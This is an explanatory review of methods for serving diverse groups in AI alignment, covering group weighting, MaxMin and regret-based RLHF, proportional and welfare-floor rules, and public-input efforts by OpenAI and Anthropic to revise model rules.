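One result appears to favour equal group weights. In *Demographic Pluralism*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) used language models to simulate the opinions of demographic groups, such as Muslim women over 65 in Pakistan, then combined those opinions to predict how a whole country answered a survey question. Across 28,763 country-question pairs, equal weights predicted the answers better overall than population weights.

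The difference between equal weights and population weights was small. With one of the four models, equal weights scored 0.268 and population weights 0.275 on a measure of distance where 0 is a perfect prediction. An earlier method scored 0.355 with the same model. The other gaps between equal and population weights were similar or smaller.

The predictions were meant to match national survey results, which are meant to count each person once. Equal weights came closer because the simulations tended to be slightly worse for the larger groups. Suppose 80 per cent of a country belongs to a group in which 60 per cent support a policy, and 20 per cent to a group in which 40 per cent do. National support is 56 per cent. If a language model wrongly puts support in the large group at 80 per cent but gets the small group right, population weights give 72 per cent and equal weights give 60, which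 is closer only because the bad estimate has less influence.

Wu and colleagues offer this explanation themselves and caution that equal weighting is not a universal fairness rule. Their evidence for the explanation is fairly weak, since the link between a group's size and its error was slight, and absent in rich countries on the full set of questions. They also measured each group's error against the whole country's answers, not those of the group's own members. The population weights contained errors because the researchers estimated them by multiplying separate figures for age, religion and other traits as if these were unrelated. With exact group sizes and accurate opinions for every group, population weights would reproduce the national result by definition.

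## Training methods that protect small or badly served groups

Survey weights and copied answers don't help a group that is a minority in the population itself, such as the college chatbot's low-income students. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) traces the poor treatment of such groups to training models on a single averaged objective, and concludes that corrections after deployment address only the symptoms.

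Researchers have also proposed training the model for whichever group it serves worst, giving each opinion influence in proportion to its support, building a reward model for each country, or maximising total welfare while limiting the harm to any person or group.

### Training for the worst-off group

In the three-group example, A is worth 0 to Groups 2 and 3, and C is worth 0 to Group 1. B is worth at least 1 to everyone, so maximin picks B. A language model can get a better result by varying its answers. If it answers A half the time, B 40 per cent of the time and C 10 per cent, every group gets an average of 1.4, and no other mix gives the worst-off group more.

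Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, applied this rule to language models. Their objective is to find the model π that maximises

min over groups u of Rᵤ(π),

minus the usual penalty for moving away from the original model. Rᵤ(π) is the average score that group u's own reward model gives to π's answers.

Feedback datasets rarely record which group a person belongs to, so the method first finds the groups using a form of expectation-maximisation, which alternates between assigning people to groups and fitting a model to each group.

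1. The researchers choose a number of groups and start with one reward model for each.
2. The computer assigns each person to the reward model that makes her recorded choices most probable.
3. It refits each reward model to the choices of the people assigned to it, then repeats steps 2 and 3 until the groups settle.
4. During reinforcement learning, it repeatedly finds the group with the lowest average score and adjusts the language model towards that group's preferences.

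The paper also proves a lower bound on how much a group loses by sharing a single reward model instead of having one trained for it alone. The loss is at least a constant times ε × (1 − the group's share of the feedback), where ε measures how far the group's preferences are from those of the other groups. Shrinking a group from half the feedback to almost none only doubles this minimum loss, so having unusual preferences can matter more than being small.

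In a small test with GPT-2, 80 per cent of simulated users liked positive film reviews and 20 per cent liked short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced long, positive reviews, while MaxMin training produced short, positive ones. The conflict was easy to resolve because one review can satisfy both groups.

A larger test used Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 simulating users with different tastes. A single reward model predicted the second group's choices with 70 per cent accuracy when the two groups were equally common, but with 42 per cent accuracy when the second group was outnumbered ten to one. The table shows how often the trained language models beat the original model by each group's standards.

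| Training | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| MaxMin | 57.5% | 60.0% |
| Single reward model, equal groups | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| Single reward model, ten to one | 55.1% | 45.1% |

The comparison with the last row overstates the method's benefit, because the MaxMin model appears to have learned from equal numbers of both kinds of user. Its win rate for the second group was 8 points higher than that of the single model trained on equal groups. For two other pairs of tastes, the gain over that model was less than 3 points for either group. Each win rate comes from about 50 prompts, so its standard error is around 7 points.

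Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) repeated the film-review test with smaller minorities. MaxMin training served the minority worse as its share fell, and the minority came close to parity with the majority only when its share reached about 20 per cent. This happens because each group's reward model learns only from that group's answers, so the smallest groups get the least accurate models. Their method, *SharedRep-RLHF*, instead learns a common set of features from everyone's answers and uses each group's own answers only to estimate how much that group values each feature. This raised win rates by up to 20 per cent compared with MaxMin training. It should help most when the groups have a lot in common.

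### Group boundaries and comparable scores

Maximin can give a different result when the same people are grouped differently. Suppose researchers group people by country, and Groups 1 and 3 live in the same country. Their combined average is 1.57 for A, 1.00 for B and 2.14 for C. Group 2 still values C at 2, so C's worst result is now 2, and maximin chooses C over B. Group 1 still gets nothing from C, but the country's average doesn't show this.

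Sorting people by their choices avoids relying on official categories, but it can separate people who differ only in what they know. If a tenth of Group 1 prefer A to B only because they haven't heard about a drawback of A, the algorithm may put them in a separate group, and training would then protect a preference they would drop if they knew about the drawback.

Maximin also requires comparing groups' utility levels, which developers can't infer from people's choices. If we add 5 to all of Group 1's utilities, its members make the same choices, but Group 1 is no longer the worst off under any option, so maximin picks C. So the group that counts as worst off depends partly on where developers set each reward model's zero point.

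Mukherjee and colleagues prove that, in their setting, the group with the lowest reward is the one whose preferred answers are most spread out, as measured by entropy. This suggests that a group could count as badly served simply because its members don't mind much which answer they get.

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, use regret instead, which removes the problem of zero points. A group's regret is the reward it would get from a model trained for it alone, minus the reward it gets from the shared model. The method minimizes the largest regret of any group.

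In the three-group example, the largest regret is 10 for A, 9 for B and 2 for C, so this rule picks C, while maximin picks B. The choice still depends on how each group's utilities are scaled. If every group's utilities run from 0 to 1, the largest regrets are 1 for A, 0.9 for B and 1 for C, so the rule picks B.

One algorithm estimates the probability that each person belongs to each group. It then trains one language model per group by direct preference optimisation, weighting each person's choices by those probabilities. To combine the groups, it trains a shared model on everyone's data, starting with equal group weights. It measures each group's regret, raises the weights of groups with high regret, and repeats the process with the new weights.

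They tested this on simulated people whose answers followed national polling results: 15 per cent from Britain, 20 per cent from Indonesia, 30 per cent from Mexico and 35 per cent from Pakistan. The largest regret was 3.18 with ordinary training and 1.73 with the new method. Mexico was the worst-served country in both cases, although Britain and Indonesia had fewer people. In a second dataset of invented personalities, the largest regret fell from 4.14 to 3.44.

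### Why two options can't reveal hidden groups

Both methods need to work out the groups from people's choices. Chidambaram and colleagues show that this is impossible when each person makes only one choice between two options, however many people take part.

Suppose half the population strongly prefers long answers and the other half prefers short ones just as strongly. Every pairwise comparison among short, medium and long answers then splits 50 to 50. The same would happen if nobody cared about length, so a sharply divided population and an indifferent one produce the same data.

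Asking people to pick the best of a short, a medium and a long answer can distinguish a population that is indifferent to length from one that is divided over it. If nobody cares about length, each answer gets a third of the choices. In the divided population, the medium answer gets only about 5 per cent if each step in length changes an answer's score by 3 units on the Bradley-Terry scale.

The general proof comes from earlier work in econometrics. It assumes that each person's score for an answer is a weighted sum of known features, that the answers vary enough, and that the answers shown to each person do not depend on that person's preferences.

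In the dataset of invented personalities, two of the three types had exactly opposite preferences, and each simulated person made one choice. When people chose between two options, the best model predicted the opposed types' preferences with 52 and 55 per cent accuracy. When they chose between three, accuracy was 58 per cent for both types. Models trained with the true labels and plenty of data reached 76 and 77 per cent, so adding a third option closed only part of the gap.

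The alternative is to collect many varied choices between two answers from each person, but the number required grows with the number of features in the reward model. Community Alignment, whose annotators repeatedly picked from four answers, should be more useful for finding hidden groups than a dataset with one pair per person. Good data doesn't remove the algorithm's assumption that people fall into a fixed number of types, when their preferences probably vary continuously. The algorithm's results can also depend on the groups it starts with.

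### Influence in proportion to support

Another approach gives each opinion influence in proportion to the number of people who hold it, without trying to find the worst-off group. The simplest such rule is random dictatorship, which picks a person at random and gives the answer she ranks first. In the three-group example, it gives answer A 55 per cent of the time, B 30 per cent and C 15 per cent.

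Pooled pairwise data aren't enough to run this rule. If half the people rank the options A-B-C and half rank them C-B-A, every pair splits 50 to 50 and nobody puts B first. If half instead rank them B-A-C and half C-A-B, every pair still splits 50 to 50, but half the people put B first.

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, get as close as they can with the data available. They require a rule that satisfies four axioms:

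- Monotonicity: moving an option up in people's rankings never makes it less likely.
- Pareto efficiency: if everyone prefers one option to another, the rule favours it.
- Population-proportional alignment: an option's probability is at least α times the share of people who rank it first. The strength α lies between 0 and 1 and can vary with the population.
- Population-bounded manipulability: by misreporting, a group with share w can't raise its favourite's probability above γ₁w + γ₂, where γ₁ is positive and γ₁ + γ₂ = 1.

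Random dictatorship satisfies all four. Ordinary RLHF, which follows the Borda count, fails the last two, and so do maximal lotteries.

The new method starts from the fact that anyone who ranks an option first will choose it in every comparison. The share of people who do so therefore can't exceed the option's worst result against any rival, which Kim and colleagues call uᵢ. They make each option's probability proportional to this upper limit:

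P(i) = uᵢ / (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₘ).

In the three-group example, the worst results are 0.55 for A, 0.45 for B and 0.15 for C. Dividing each by their sum, 1.15, gives probabilities of 48, 39 and 13 per cent. B gets more than its 30 per cent share of first choices because the data can't show how many of the people who prefer B to A also rank B first.

A lie that works under the Borda count backfires here. If Group 1 members making up 30 per cent of the population claim to prefer C to B, C's limit rises to 0.45 and A's probability falls from 48 to 38 per cent. The general guarantee against manipulation is loose, though, because it only stops a group with share w from raising its favourite's probability above (1 + w)/2, which is 55 per cent for a group making up a tenth of the population.

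Kim and colleagues tested the method with 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. Each film's probability of being recommended was at least 49 per cent of its share of first choices, whereas ordinary RLHF gave some people's favourites no chance. But the recommended film beat a randomly chosen one only 60 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent for RLHF. Some such trade-off is unavoidable because no rule can both guarantee proportional influence and always pick an option that beats every other by a majority. Developers can adjust a setting to move gradually from proportional influence towards majority choice.

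The results for language models were weaker. With ten invented questions about favourite colours, the worst-served colour got 9 per cent of its proportional share, compared with none under direct preference optimisation. The method made almost no difference when simulated users preferred different levels of expertise (14 per cent, compared with 13 per cent under direct preference optimisation).

The axiom about proportions depends only on first choices, so it makes no difference whether a group finds its second choice nearly as good as its first or ruinous. The method is also sensitive to paraphrases. If C appears in two nearly identical versions, each keeps a limit of 0.15, and their combined probability rises from 13 to 23 per cent. Proportional influence also suits questions of taste, such as favourite films, better than questions with a correct or safe answer. A chatbot shouldn't repeat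 a medical myth a tenth of the time because a tenth of people want it to.

### A reward model for each country

*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) builds separate reward models for seven countries in PRISM instead of combining the groups, so that developers can steer a language model towards a particular country's preferences. PRISM has few participants from most countries, so the researchers try to get more out of these small samples by comparing each choice with the scores of a general reward model trained on other data.

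Their method has two steps. Filtering removes choices that the general model already predicts, which leaves between a third and half of the data. Weighting then reduces the influence of choices that strongly contradict the general model. If a person prefers answer a to answer b, and the general model scores them g(a) and g(b), her choice gets the weight

W = min(exp((g(a) − g(b))/β), 1).

With β = 1, a choice with a 25 per cent probability under the general model has a weight of 1/3, and one with a 10 per cent probability has a weight of 1/9. The researchers expect mild disagreements to reflect real cultural differences, and large ones to include more mistakes and extreme views.

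The table shows the percentage of unseen choices that each version predicted correctly, using a reward model from the OpenAssistant project.

| Country | General model | Trained on all the country's choices | Filtering only | Weighting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chile | 54.5 | 60.0 | 51.6 | 58.9 | 61.1 |
| South Africa | 64.1 | 61.8 | 39.6 | 64.8 | 60.4 |
| New Zealand | 56.6 | 62.6 | 52.8 | 59.0 | 61.9 |
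| Australia | 59.6 | 59.9 | 41.8 | 60.2 | 59.2 |
| Mexico | 51.6 | 60.9 | 52.9 | 56.8 | 67.7 |
| Israel | 63.0 | 66.0 | 39.7 | 65.6 | 64.3 |
| Canada | 60.4 | 63.6 | 49.7 | 62.6 | 64.5 |
| Average | 58.6 | 62.1 | 46.9 | 61.1 | 62.7 |

Using both steps helped most in Mexico, with a gain of almost 7 points over ordinary training. It did worse than ordinary training in South Africa, New Zealand, Australia and Israel, and the average gain was 0.6 points. Better settings raised the average gain to 1.3 points, but New Zealand's model still did slightly worse than with ordinary training.

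On average, filtering alone did worse than guessing. A model trained only on the choices where a country differs from the mainstream probably learns to go against the mainstream on every question, including the many where the country agrees with it.

With Tülu 3, a larger and more recent reward model, there was little room for improvement. Ordinary training averaged 62.9 per cent, weighting 63.0 and both steps together 61.4. In a separate test on national polling questions, the method scored 8 to 10 points higher than the general model for Chile, Mexico and Canada but slightly lower for Australia. The researchers left New Zealand and Israel out of that test because the method had not beaten ordinary training for those countries.

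Weighting can also suppress the preferences it is meant to capture. On choices where a country disagreed with the general model, ordinary training produced correct predictions 27 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for weighting alone. Oh and colleagues regard a very high score on these choices as a possible sign of bias, which is reasonable if many of the choices are mistakes. But if people in a country sincerely hold a view that most others reject, the method counts that view least.

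Oh and colleagues warn that national averages can hide minorities within a country and reinforce stereotypes. The data are all in English, so the Mexican and Chilean models may not reflect what people there prefer in Spanish. Small samples make both problems worse. The researchers required only a little over 20 participants per country and held back 15 per cent of them for testing, so the reward model for a country with 40 participants is tested on about six people.

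### Total welfare with limits on harm

Wojtowicz, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, describe a model by what its decisions give to each person. They consider a model that chooses between two options at a time, and describe each option by a list of features. The model's impact is a list showing how much more of each feature its choices deliver, on average, than tossing a coin would. Person n's welfare is then

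Uₙ = θₙ₁ψ₁ + θₙ₂ψ₂ + … + θₙₖψₖ,

where ψⱼ is the impact on feature j and θₙⱼ is how much person n values that feature.

For example, suppose a food charity's system sends donations to areas that have a poverty rate 2 points higher, but are 1 kilometre further away, than those a coin toss would choose. A pantry manager who values each point of poverty at 2 and doesn't mind the distance gets a welfare of 2 × 2 = 4. A volunteer driver who values each point at 1 and each kilometre at −3 gets 2 − 3 = −1, so she is worse off than with a coin toss.

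The objective is to maximise the weighted sum of everyone's welfare while keeping each person above a floor:

maximise w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ, subject to Uᵢ ≥ bᵢ for every person i.

Developers can also set minimum welfare levels, or floors, for groups. Because welfare is a simple sum of impacts, maximising total welfare while meeting these floors is a linear programme, which computers can solve exactly. Developers then convert the best impact back into a working model. The result is the same as if they had maximised total welfare with extra weight for the people who would otherwise fall below their floor.

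In the three-group example, always choosing C gives the highest possible average, 2.10, but leaves Group 1 with 0, so the largest group is the one that needs protection. Guaranteeing every group at least 0.5 lowers the best average to 1.85, and guaranteeing at least 1 lowers it to 1.60. Enforcing either floor is equivalent to raising Group 1's weight from 55 to 70 per cent.

Wojtowicz and colleagues compared four ways of setting up the model: maximum total welfare, pooled RLHF, random dictatorship and welfare with floors. They used real choices about kidney allocation, donations by 412 Food Rescue, trolley problems from the Moral Machine and chatbot answers from Community Alignment.

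In the kidney and food data, people mostly agreed about which features were good but differed over how much they mattered, while in the Moral Machine and Community Alignment data they often wanted opposite things. Among 2,387 Community Alignment annotators, all three methods without floors left some people worse off than a coin toss would. A floor of zero prevented this but lowered average welfare, and higher floors lowered it further. This loss came from a small number of people whose floors were binding, and including them made everyone else worse off.

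The researchers also found a use for random dictatorship. Pooled RLHF rewards exaggeration, because someone who slightly prefers an answer gains influence by choosing it every time. Under random dictatorship, only the side she favours counts, so she has no reason to exaggerate. Unknown first choices aren't a problem here, because this model only decides between two options and the vote on each pair is enough. Developers also don't need a separate model for every person, since one model can at least approximately reproduce the lottery's average effects.

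However, random dictatorship ignores how much is at stake. If 20 per cent of students had low incomes, the college chatbot would mention the grant only a fifth of the time and achieve a fifth of the possible welfare gain. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the loss can be arbitrarily large in the worst case, although they found no such extreme losses in their four datasets. At the highest level of consistency they tested, welfare varied less between people under random dictatorship than under maximum total welfare or pooled RLHF.

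All these results assume that a person's welfare is a weighted sum of the chosen features. The researchers estimated the weights from people's choices, so someone who answers consistently appears to have more at stake, as in the Moral Machine's summary model. Total welfare therefore still depends on comparing different people's units of utility. A floor of zero avoids that comparison because it compares each person only with how she would fare under a coin toss.

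### What protecting a tiny group can cost

Maximin does not account for group size. If Group 1 shrinks to 1 per cent of the population and Group 3 grows to 69 per cent, maximin still chooses B over C, which gives an average of 1.60 instead of 7.50. Each member of Group 3 loses 9 units so that each member of Group 1 can gain 1.

Someone committed to maximin can accept this because they believe that gains to people who are already better off never justify leaving anyone at zero. This is coherent, but it requires a lot of confidence in the scores. A group that small has the least accurate reward model, so an error in estimating what its members want could make everyone else worse off.

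A more moderate reply is to use a rule between the average and the minimum. Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026), in *APPA*, describe an earlier proposal that combines N rewards as

(1/α) × ln((exp(αr₁) + … + exp(αr_N))/N).

As α approaches 0, this becomes the average, and as α becomes very negative, it approaches the minimum. If each group counts once, C wins the three-group example at α = −0.5 and B wins at α = −1. If each person counts once and Group 1 is only 1 per cent of the population, C wins even at α = −1. Counting people instead of groups therefore limits how much others can lose to protect a tiny group, but someone still has to choose α.

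Srewa and colleagues instead adjust the weights during training, so that a group gets more weight while the model serves it badly. A group whose recent rewards averaged 0.6 gets about seven times the weight of one whose rewards averaged 0.8, but no group's weight falls to zero. In tests on survey questions with three small language models, this method improved the worst-served group's result by up to 28 per cent compared with plain averaging. In most tests, it also gave a better overall result than training only for the worst-served group. The target preferences came from another model's predictions of each group's answers, so the tests don't show whether the people in those groups would be more satisfied.

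Floors can be expensive too. When Group 1 is 1 per cent of the population, guaranteeing it just 0.5 lowers the best possible average from 7.50 to 5.63. Wojtowicz and colleagues therefore propose limiting how far the model can reduce everyone else's welfare in order to accommodate one person. They also suggest a "public spirit" rule, which allows a personal loss if it brings a large enough gain for the population:

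(1 − γ) × personal loss ≤ γ × gain in average welfare.

With γ = 0.5, people accept losses no larger than the average gain. Each member of Group 1 loses one unit in the move from B to C. The rule allows the move when Group 1 is 1 per cent of the population, because the average rises by 5.90, but forbids it when the group is 55 per cent, because the average rises by only 0.50.

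## OpenAI's use of public input to revise its rules for models

The methods in the previous section train a model directly on people's choices. A company can also use those choices to revise its written rules, then train its models to follow those rules. OpenAI tried this in 2025 with the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave.

Each rule in the Model Spec has a level of authority. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list five levels, which the company introduced in September 2025: root, system, developer, user and guideline. Nobody can override a root-level rule during a conversation. The lower levels contain defaults that users can change. For example, a user can override the default against abuse by asking a chatbot to make fun of her. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the Model Spec is partly a target and that training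 may lag behind it, so a new rule may not immediately change a model's behavior.

### Comparing people's rankings with the rules

For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries judged chatbot answers. Around a third lived in the United States. All participants could read English, but they could explain their choices in their own languages. OpenAI describes no weighting by population, so US residents had about a third of the influence.

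Each participant reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts without reading the Model Spec. OpenAI had selected prompts for which people might reasonably disagree about the best answer. One was about whether a universal basic income would help the US economy, and another came from a manager who wanted to avoid hiring women without being sued. Participants ranked four answers to each prompt and explained their ranking. A model had written three of the answers to represent different opinions about how to respond, and the fourth came from GPT-4o.

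OpenAI then had a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. People agreed with this "Model Spec Ranker" about 80 per cent of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

Four answers make six pairs. If the 80 per cent refers to pairs, the ranker and a typical participant put about five of the six in the same order, while a random ranking would match on three on average. But we can't tell from this how much of the agreement comes from the Model Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that the ranker had already been trained on data related to human preferences, which probably affected how it interpreted the rules. It might have ranked the answers much as people do even without the rules. Having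 the same model rank them without the Model Spec would help settle this.

### Turning disagreements into proposals

OpenAI used two methods to turn the largest disagreements into proposed changes to the Model Spec. In the automated method, a reasoning model read people's rankings and explanations, suggested new wording, and had the ranker apply the revised rules. It kept the suggestions that brought the ranker's rankings closer to the participants'. One version looked for broad patterns in large batches of conversations, another examined one conversation at a time, and their proposals overlapped substantially.

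In the other method, a researcher read the responses and wrote the proposals. A reasoning model then checked whether participants' explanations supported each proposal, contradicted it or were irrelevant to it. The researcher noticed, for example, that participants would want a chatbot to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. But a researcher can't read every response from a much larger group.

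The automated method is also partly circular, because the same ranker helps identify the disagreements and test the solutions. New wording could raise agreement only because of how that ranker processes it, and OpenAI acknowledges that a different model could give different results. OpenAI also didn't ask participants whether they endorsed the final proposals. Someone who prefers a frank answer about one conspiracy theory may not want a general rule that chatbots should be franker.

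### What OpenAI adopted, deferred and rejected

OpenAI separated clarifications, which fit the existing principles, from changes to the principles themselves. It was less willing to change rules with more authority. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) and LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), two outside summaries of the study, describe the same three outcomes:

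- **Adopted:** a clarification that models may write persuasive political content for a broad audience, whatever the topic and even if it concerns a particular politician or party.
- **Deferred:** allowing erotica for consenting adults. A large share of participants supported this, and OpenAI had already said it intended to allow it, but the company wanted more research and product work first.
- **Rejected:** more political content tailored to particular people or groups. Many participants wanted this, but OpenAI considered the risk of large-scale individual targeting too great.

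The adopted change, one of several, gave participants some of what they wanted on political content but made clearer that the permission didn't extend to tailored messages. OpenAI's campaigning rules also prohibit individualised campaign messages for distribution, even if a person reviews them first.

### Risks that participants could not see

The internal reviewers considered whether a permissive rule could enable mass manipulation, whether a model could reliably infer a user's intent, and what changes were already planned for OpenAI's products. Participants had none of this information and judged each prompt separately. A message tailored to one voter may look harmless to someone who isn't thinking about a campaign that sends a million such messages. People who ranked answers involving erotica didn't have to consider children's safety or the risk that users become emotionally dependent.

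This information asymmetry can justify overriding participants if the missing facts would change their minds. Suppose 60 per cent of participants favour tailored political messages. If a third of those supporters would change their minds after learning about mass targeting, support drops to 40 per cent, and rejecting the proposal matches what most participants would want if they were informed. If only a tenth would, support is still 54 per cent. OpenAI didn't measure how many would change their minds, so we don't know which case is closer to the truth.

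If people know the risks and still accept them, they disagree with OpenAI about values, and its extra information is no longer a reason for its view to prevail. There may be other reasons, since mass political manipulation can harm people who never use the chatbot, and approval from most survey participants doesn't settle what risks those people should bear. But that argument is about whose interests count, and OpenAI's reviewers have no special expertise on that question.

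Deferring the change on erotica is easier to defend, because OpenAI and many participants both wanted the change and OpenAI was better placed to judge whether its safeguards were ready. Still, without a published standard for readiness, OpenAI can defer the change for as long as it likes.

Outsiders can check only part of this reasoning. OpenAI released the participants' data, so anyone can study what the participants wanted. But most of the evidence for overriding them would be internal, including records of misuse, tests of how well models infer intent, and product plans. A scandal over political manipulation would also hurt OpenAI's business as well as the public, and one of the Model Spec's three stated goals is to maintain the company's "license to operate". Concern for safety and concern for reputation would both lead to the same decision, so outsiders can't tell from the decision which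 mattered more.

OpenAI could tell participants about the risks and ask them again, or let an independent auditor examine the confidential evidence. Disclosing some details would help people misuse the models. A later section describes a proposal to have AI agents deliberate about such confidential matters on people's behalf.

### CoVal and the reasons behind choices

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) released criteria that participants in the 2025 study had rated or written, to show why people preferred some answers to others. After ranking the four answers to a prompt, participants rated six criteria for a good answer, such as presenting arguments on both sides, from −10 (the answer should avoid this) to 10 (it should do this). They could also add and rate their own criteria. After cleaning, the dataset had 986 prompts and around 15,000 criteria.

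The researchers also used the criteria to score new answers. In the full version, each criterion that an answer satisfies contributes

mean rating × (number of raters)^¼

to its score. They add up the contributions and divide by the highest achievable total.

The fourth root of 16 is 2, so a criterion with 16 raters counts only twice as much as one with a single rater and the same average rating. A criterion needs 81 raters to count three times as much. If one person writes a criterion and rates it 10, it contributes as much as a criterion that 16 people rate 5 on average.

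Participants couldn't see the criteria that others had written, so each written criterion has only its author's rating. Everyone else might have agreed with it, which is a reason not to discount the written criteria too heavily. But people probably care more than others do about the criteria they write, which would make their ratings too high as estimates of what the whole group thinks.

The rule gives extra influence to people who write many criteria. An average prompt has 15.4 criteria. If cleaning removed none of the six original criteria, about nine were written by participants and have a single rater each. Suppose those nine have ratings of 8, while 16 people rate the original six at 5 on average. The participant-written criteria then contribute up to 9 × 8 = 72 points and the original ones up to 6 × 5 × 2 = 60. This is another group weight that depends on who responded, in this case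 on who chose to write criteria.

Averaging can also hide disagreement. If 12 people rate a criterion 3 and another 4 rate it −9, the mean is 0 and the criterion has no effect.

### How four criteria leave out minority views

The full set often contains conflicting criteria, so the researchers made a shorter version, CoVal-core. They used language models and human review to reword every criterion as something the answer should do, combine duplicates, and choose up to four compatible criteria with the highest average ratings for each prompt. About 95 per cent of prompts ended up with four.

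A majority can easily take all four places. Suppose 70 per cent of raters give each of four criteria a 6, and the other 30 per cent give them 0. The minority rates a fifth criterion 9, and the majority rates it 0. The majority's criteria each average 4.2 and the minority's averages 2.7, so the minority gets none of the four places, although a proportional rule would give it about one. If the minority's criterion also contradicts one of the majority's, the compatibility rule would exclude it even if there were more places.

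One prompt asked about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. The full version includes a request for Islamic context to explain why people practise it, and another to avoid moral or religious commentary. The core version omits both but keeps a neutral tone, cited facts, simple analogies and a mention of gender equality. In another prompt, a parent asked for help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay". One of the four core criteria was to affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. Many people would support that, but a parent with traditional religious beliefs might not, and none of the core criteria reflects that view.

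Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the shorter core version often reflects the biases of the dominant perspectives among their participants. They also released the full version so that other researchers can recover what the core version leaves out.

### Testing the scores on new answers

To test whether the scores predict people's preferences, the researchers recruited 982 people, of whom 685 had taken part in the original study and 297 were new participants from 31 countries. Each person saw up to 20 prompts from a set of 140 and ranked three answers to each. One answer was the previous crowd's favourite, and the other two were a language model's rewrites of it. The model wrote one to satisfy more of the criteria and the other, without seeing the criteria, to be clearer and more helpful.

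People preferred the higher-scoring of two answers a little over 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The researchers also averaged everyone's rankings of the three answers, which is equivalent to a Borda count. The full version matched this collective ranking on 75 per cent of pairs, and the core version matched it on 76 per cent.

The second test gives higher numbers because it doesn't measure how many people disagree. Suppose every pair splits people 70 to 30. A score that always matches the majority's choice would reproduce the collective ranking perfectly but predict only 70 per cent of individual choices. If it matches the majority on three-quarters of pairs, it predicts 0.75 × 70 + 0.25 × 30 = 60 per cent, close to what the researchers found. So most of the errors in predicting individual choices could come from people disagreeing with one another, which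 no single score could fix, even with better criteria.

For the original study's answers, the full version matched the collective ranking on only 61 per cent of pairs, and the core version on 58 per cent. This is surprising, because participants had written their criteria after seeing those answers. Hitzig and colleagues caution that the two sets of answers were too different for a direct comparison. The later test was probably easier in one respect, since one of its three answers was an attempt to meet the criteria.

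The similar results for the two versions don't show that leaving out minority views is harmless. Scores on both tests depend mostly on agreement with the majority, so they barely reflect whether the people left out are worse served.

The criteria are more useful for explaining why one model scores higher than another. When asked about the conversation with the child, GPT-5 Thinking met all four core criteria. The chat version of GPT-5 missed two, which called for encouraging the parent to express unconditional love and for providing enough conversation starters and a short script. Someone who thinks a chatbot shouldn't urge parents to express unconditional love can remove that criterion and recalculate the scores. A reward model trained only on rankings has no explicit criteria that critics could dispute or remove.

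### Group-aware consensus in Anthropic's experiment

In an earlier project, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, which now runs Global Dialogues, had about 1,000 American adults propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024, *Collective Constitutional AI*). Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on Polis, an online platform that sorted them into two opinion groups according to their votes.

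The researchers selected rules by group-aware consensus, which multiplies the level of agreement in each group:

consensus = share agreeing in group 1 × share agreeing in group 2 × …

Polis calculates a rule's consensus score by multiplying the shares of each group that support it, after adjusting the shares slightly so that a few votes can't produce a 0 or a 1. Suppose there are two groups, and one has 80 per cent of the participants. If 90 per cent of its members and 20 per cent of the smaller group support a rule, overall support is 76 per cent, but the consensus score, ignoring the adjustment, is only 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. A rule that 70 per cent of each group supports has less overall support but scores 0.49.

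Unlike CoVal-core, this gives a small group considerable power to block a rule. In the three-group example, if people accept every option except the one they rank last, B scores 1, while A and C score 0 because at least one whole group rejects each of them.

As with maximin, the result depends on how the groups are divided. Suppose 90 per cent of one group and 50 per cent of another support rule S, while 60 and 70 per cent support rule T. Multiplying the shares gives S the win by 0.45 to 0.42. If the software splits the second group into two with the same opinions, that group's agreement counts twice, and T wins by 0.29 to 0.23.

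Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public's rules and another on Anthropic's rules. The model trained on the public's rules showed less bias on nine social dimensions and did equally well in tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. In 2024 Anthropic added one principle from the project, on respect for disability rights, to the rules for its Claude 3 models. Anthropic, like OpenAI, decided how much of the public's advice to use.

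Judging a rule requires seeing both the rule and the answers it produces, but neither company showed its participants both. Anthropic's participants voted on general statements without seeing the resulting answers, while OpenAI's participants saw answers without the rules that the company would infer from their choices. Neither study would reveal, for example, that a person supports impartiality in general but dislikes an impartial answer about a particular war.

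### Norms instead of preferences

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that developers shouldn't try to satisfy combined preferences. They consider a preference a poor substitute for the values and reasons behind it. People often form preferences on the spot, and sometimes have no consistent way to trade one value against another. Adding up people's preferences discards the reasons that might have helped them agree.

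They propose that an AI system should follow norms suited to its social role, such as that of a general assistant, and that everyone affected should negotiate those norms. For example, patients with very different values can accept a rule that doctors must explain the risks of treatment, because it lets each of them pursue their own aims. People don't expect a doctor's duties to be an average of what patients want.

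Norms don't remove the problem of group weights, because someone must still decide who takes part in the negotiation and what happens if it fails. Powerful groups can hold out for the norms they prefer. Existing norms can also be unjust, and people who want to change them need some way to object. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' proposal therefore depends heavily on a fair negotiation, which is at least as hard to arrange as a representative survey.

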